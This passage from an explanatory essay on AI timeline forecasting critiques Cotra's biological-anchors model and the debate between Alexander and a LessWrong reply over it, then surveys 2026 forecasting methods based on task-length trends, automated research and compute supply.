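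Alexander quotes Cotra admitting that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, because researchers can't directly measure how close they are to a transformative system. But even the study's rate is only about 1.7-fold a year, so using it unchanged would have corrected less than half of the error. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

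The next table shows how many years of steady growth it takes to get from 10^23 FLOP, roughly the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020, to three of the estimates.

| Estimate | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon, 10^38 FLOP | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution, 10^41 FLOP | 32 | 17 |

Eleven years from 2020 is 2031, close to the 2030 that Crox got when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. The last row doesn't mean that anyone will be able to rerun evolution by 2037. Growth this fast would run into the limits on money and energy described earlier, and better methods for training networks don't reduce the computation needed to simulate worms.

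Alexander also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out. Keeping only the medium-horizon estimate gives almost the same forecast, though he allows that this may have been luck. The choice would probably have mattered a lot to anyone who relied on a single estimate, since in the table the evolution estimate gives a date 11 years later than the medium-horizon one at the expected growth rate. The evolution estimate had little effect on the combined forecast because it had little weight and lower estimates balanced it.

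*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues against this defence. It describes an economist whose central forecast for growth is sensible, but who also predicts a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens arriving with new technology. The two extremes might cancel out, but a sensible government would stop trusting the economist. The reply considers including nematodes in the estimate an equally bad sign, because the computing inside individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved.

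The point about cancelling is fair, because two bad estimates that err in opposite directions don't make a method reliable. But the point about worms goes too far, because a rerun of evolution would have to simulate them too, even though their computation isn't a good guide to what engineers need.

The reply also disputes Alexander's claim that no new paradigm upset the forecast. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them do more computing while they answer a question, and the reply credits this with much of the recent speed-up. The biological estimates leave out this extra computing because they count only the computing used in training.

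The forecast can so far be judged only against other forecasts, because there is no agreement yet that general AI exists. Not everyone has moved to earlier dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its expert panel, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. It defines general AI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding standard. The institute also says that recent results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

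### What forecasters use now

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do instead of from biology. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. If it starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) after 14 months and a year's work (about 2,000 hours) after 28.

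Like Cotra's forecast, this kind combines a trend with an uncertain threshold. Alexander reports the AI Futures team's guess that AI will seriously speed up its own development once it can do tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months. But uncertainty about the threshold matters much less here. Changing it from a month to a year moves the date by 14 months, whereas the biological estimates differ by 13 orders of magnitude, or more than 12 years even at 10.7-fold annual growth. The weak point is the trend, which may not continue, and METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

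Forecasters also look at how much AI research is already automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the ratings need independent checks.

Computing still matters to these forecasts, but people now estimate its supply from company accounts and construction plans. Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) starts from two trends: Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold in a year, while the computing available to AI laboratories triples each year. If both trends continued, computing could become more expensive, whereas the 2020 forecast assumed that its price would fall steadily.

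In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt already thought the biological estimates had become less useful, because forecasters could extrapolate from the abilities of real systems. Their case has since grown stronger. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP five years later is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That is still 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution estimate, yet models trained at this scale can already do hours of skilled work.

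Today's AI systems gained their abilities by training on human writing and code. The evolution estimate could become relevant again if these methods can't take AI much beyond what people have written down. AI systems would then have to discover more for themselves, and forecasters would have to add to their compute estimates some of the search that human data now makes unnecessary. Nobody knows how much that would be, though 10^41 FLOP would be a very pessimistic guess.
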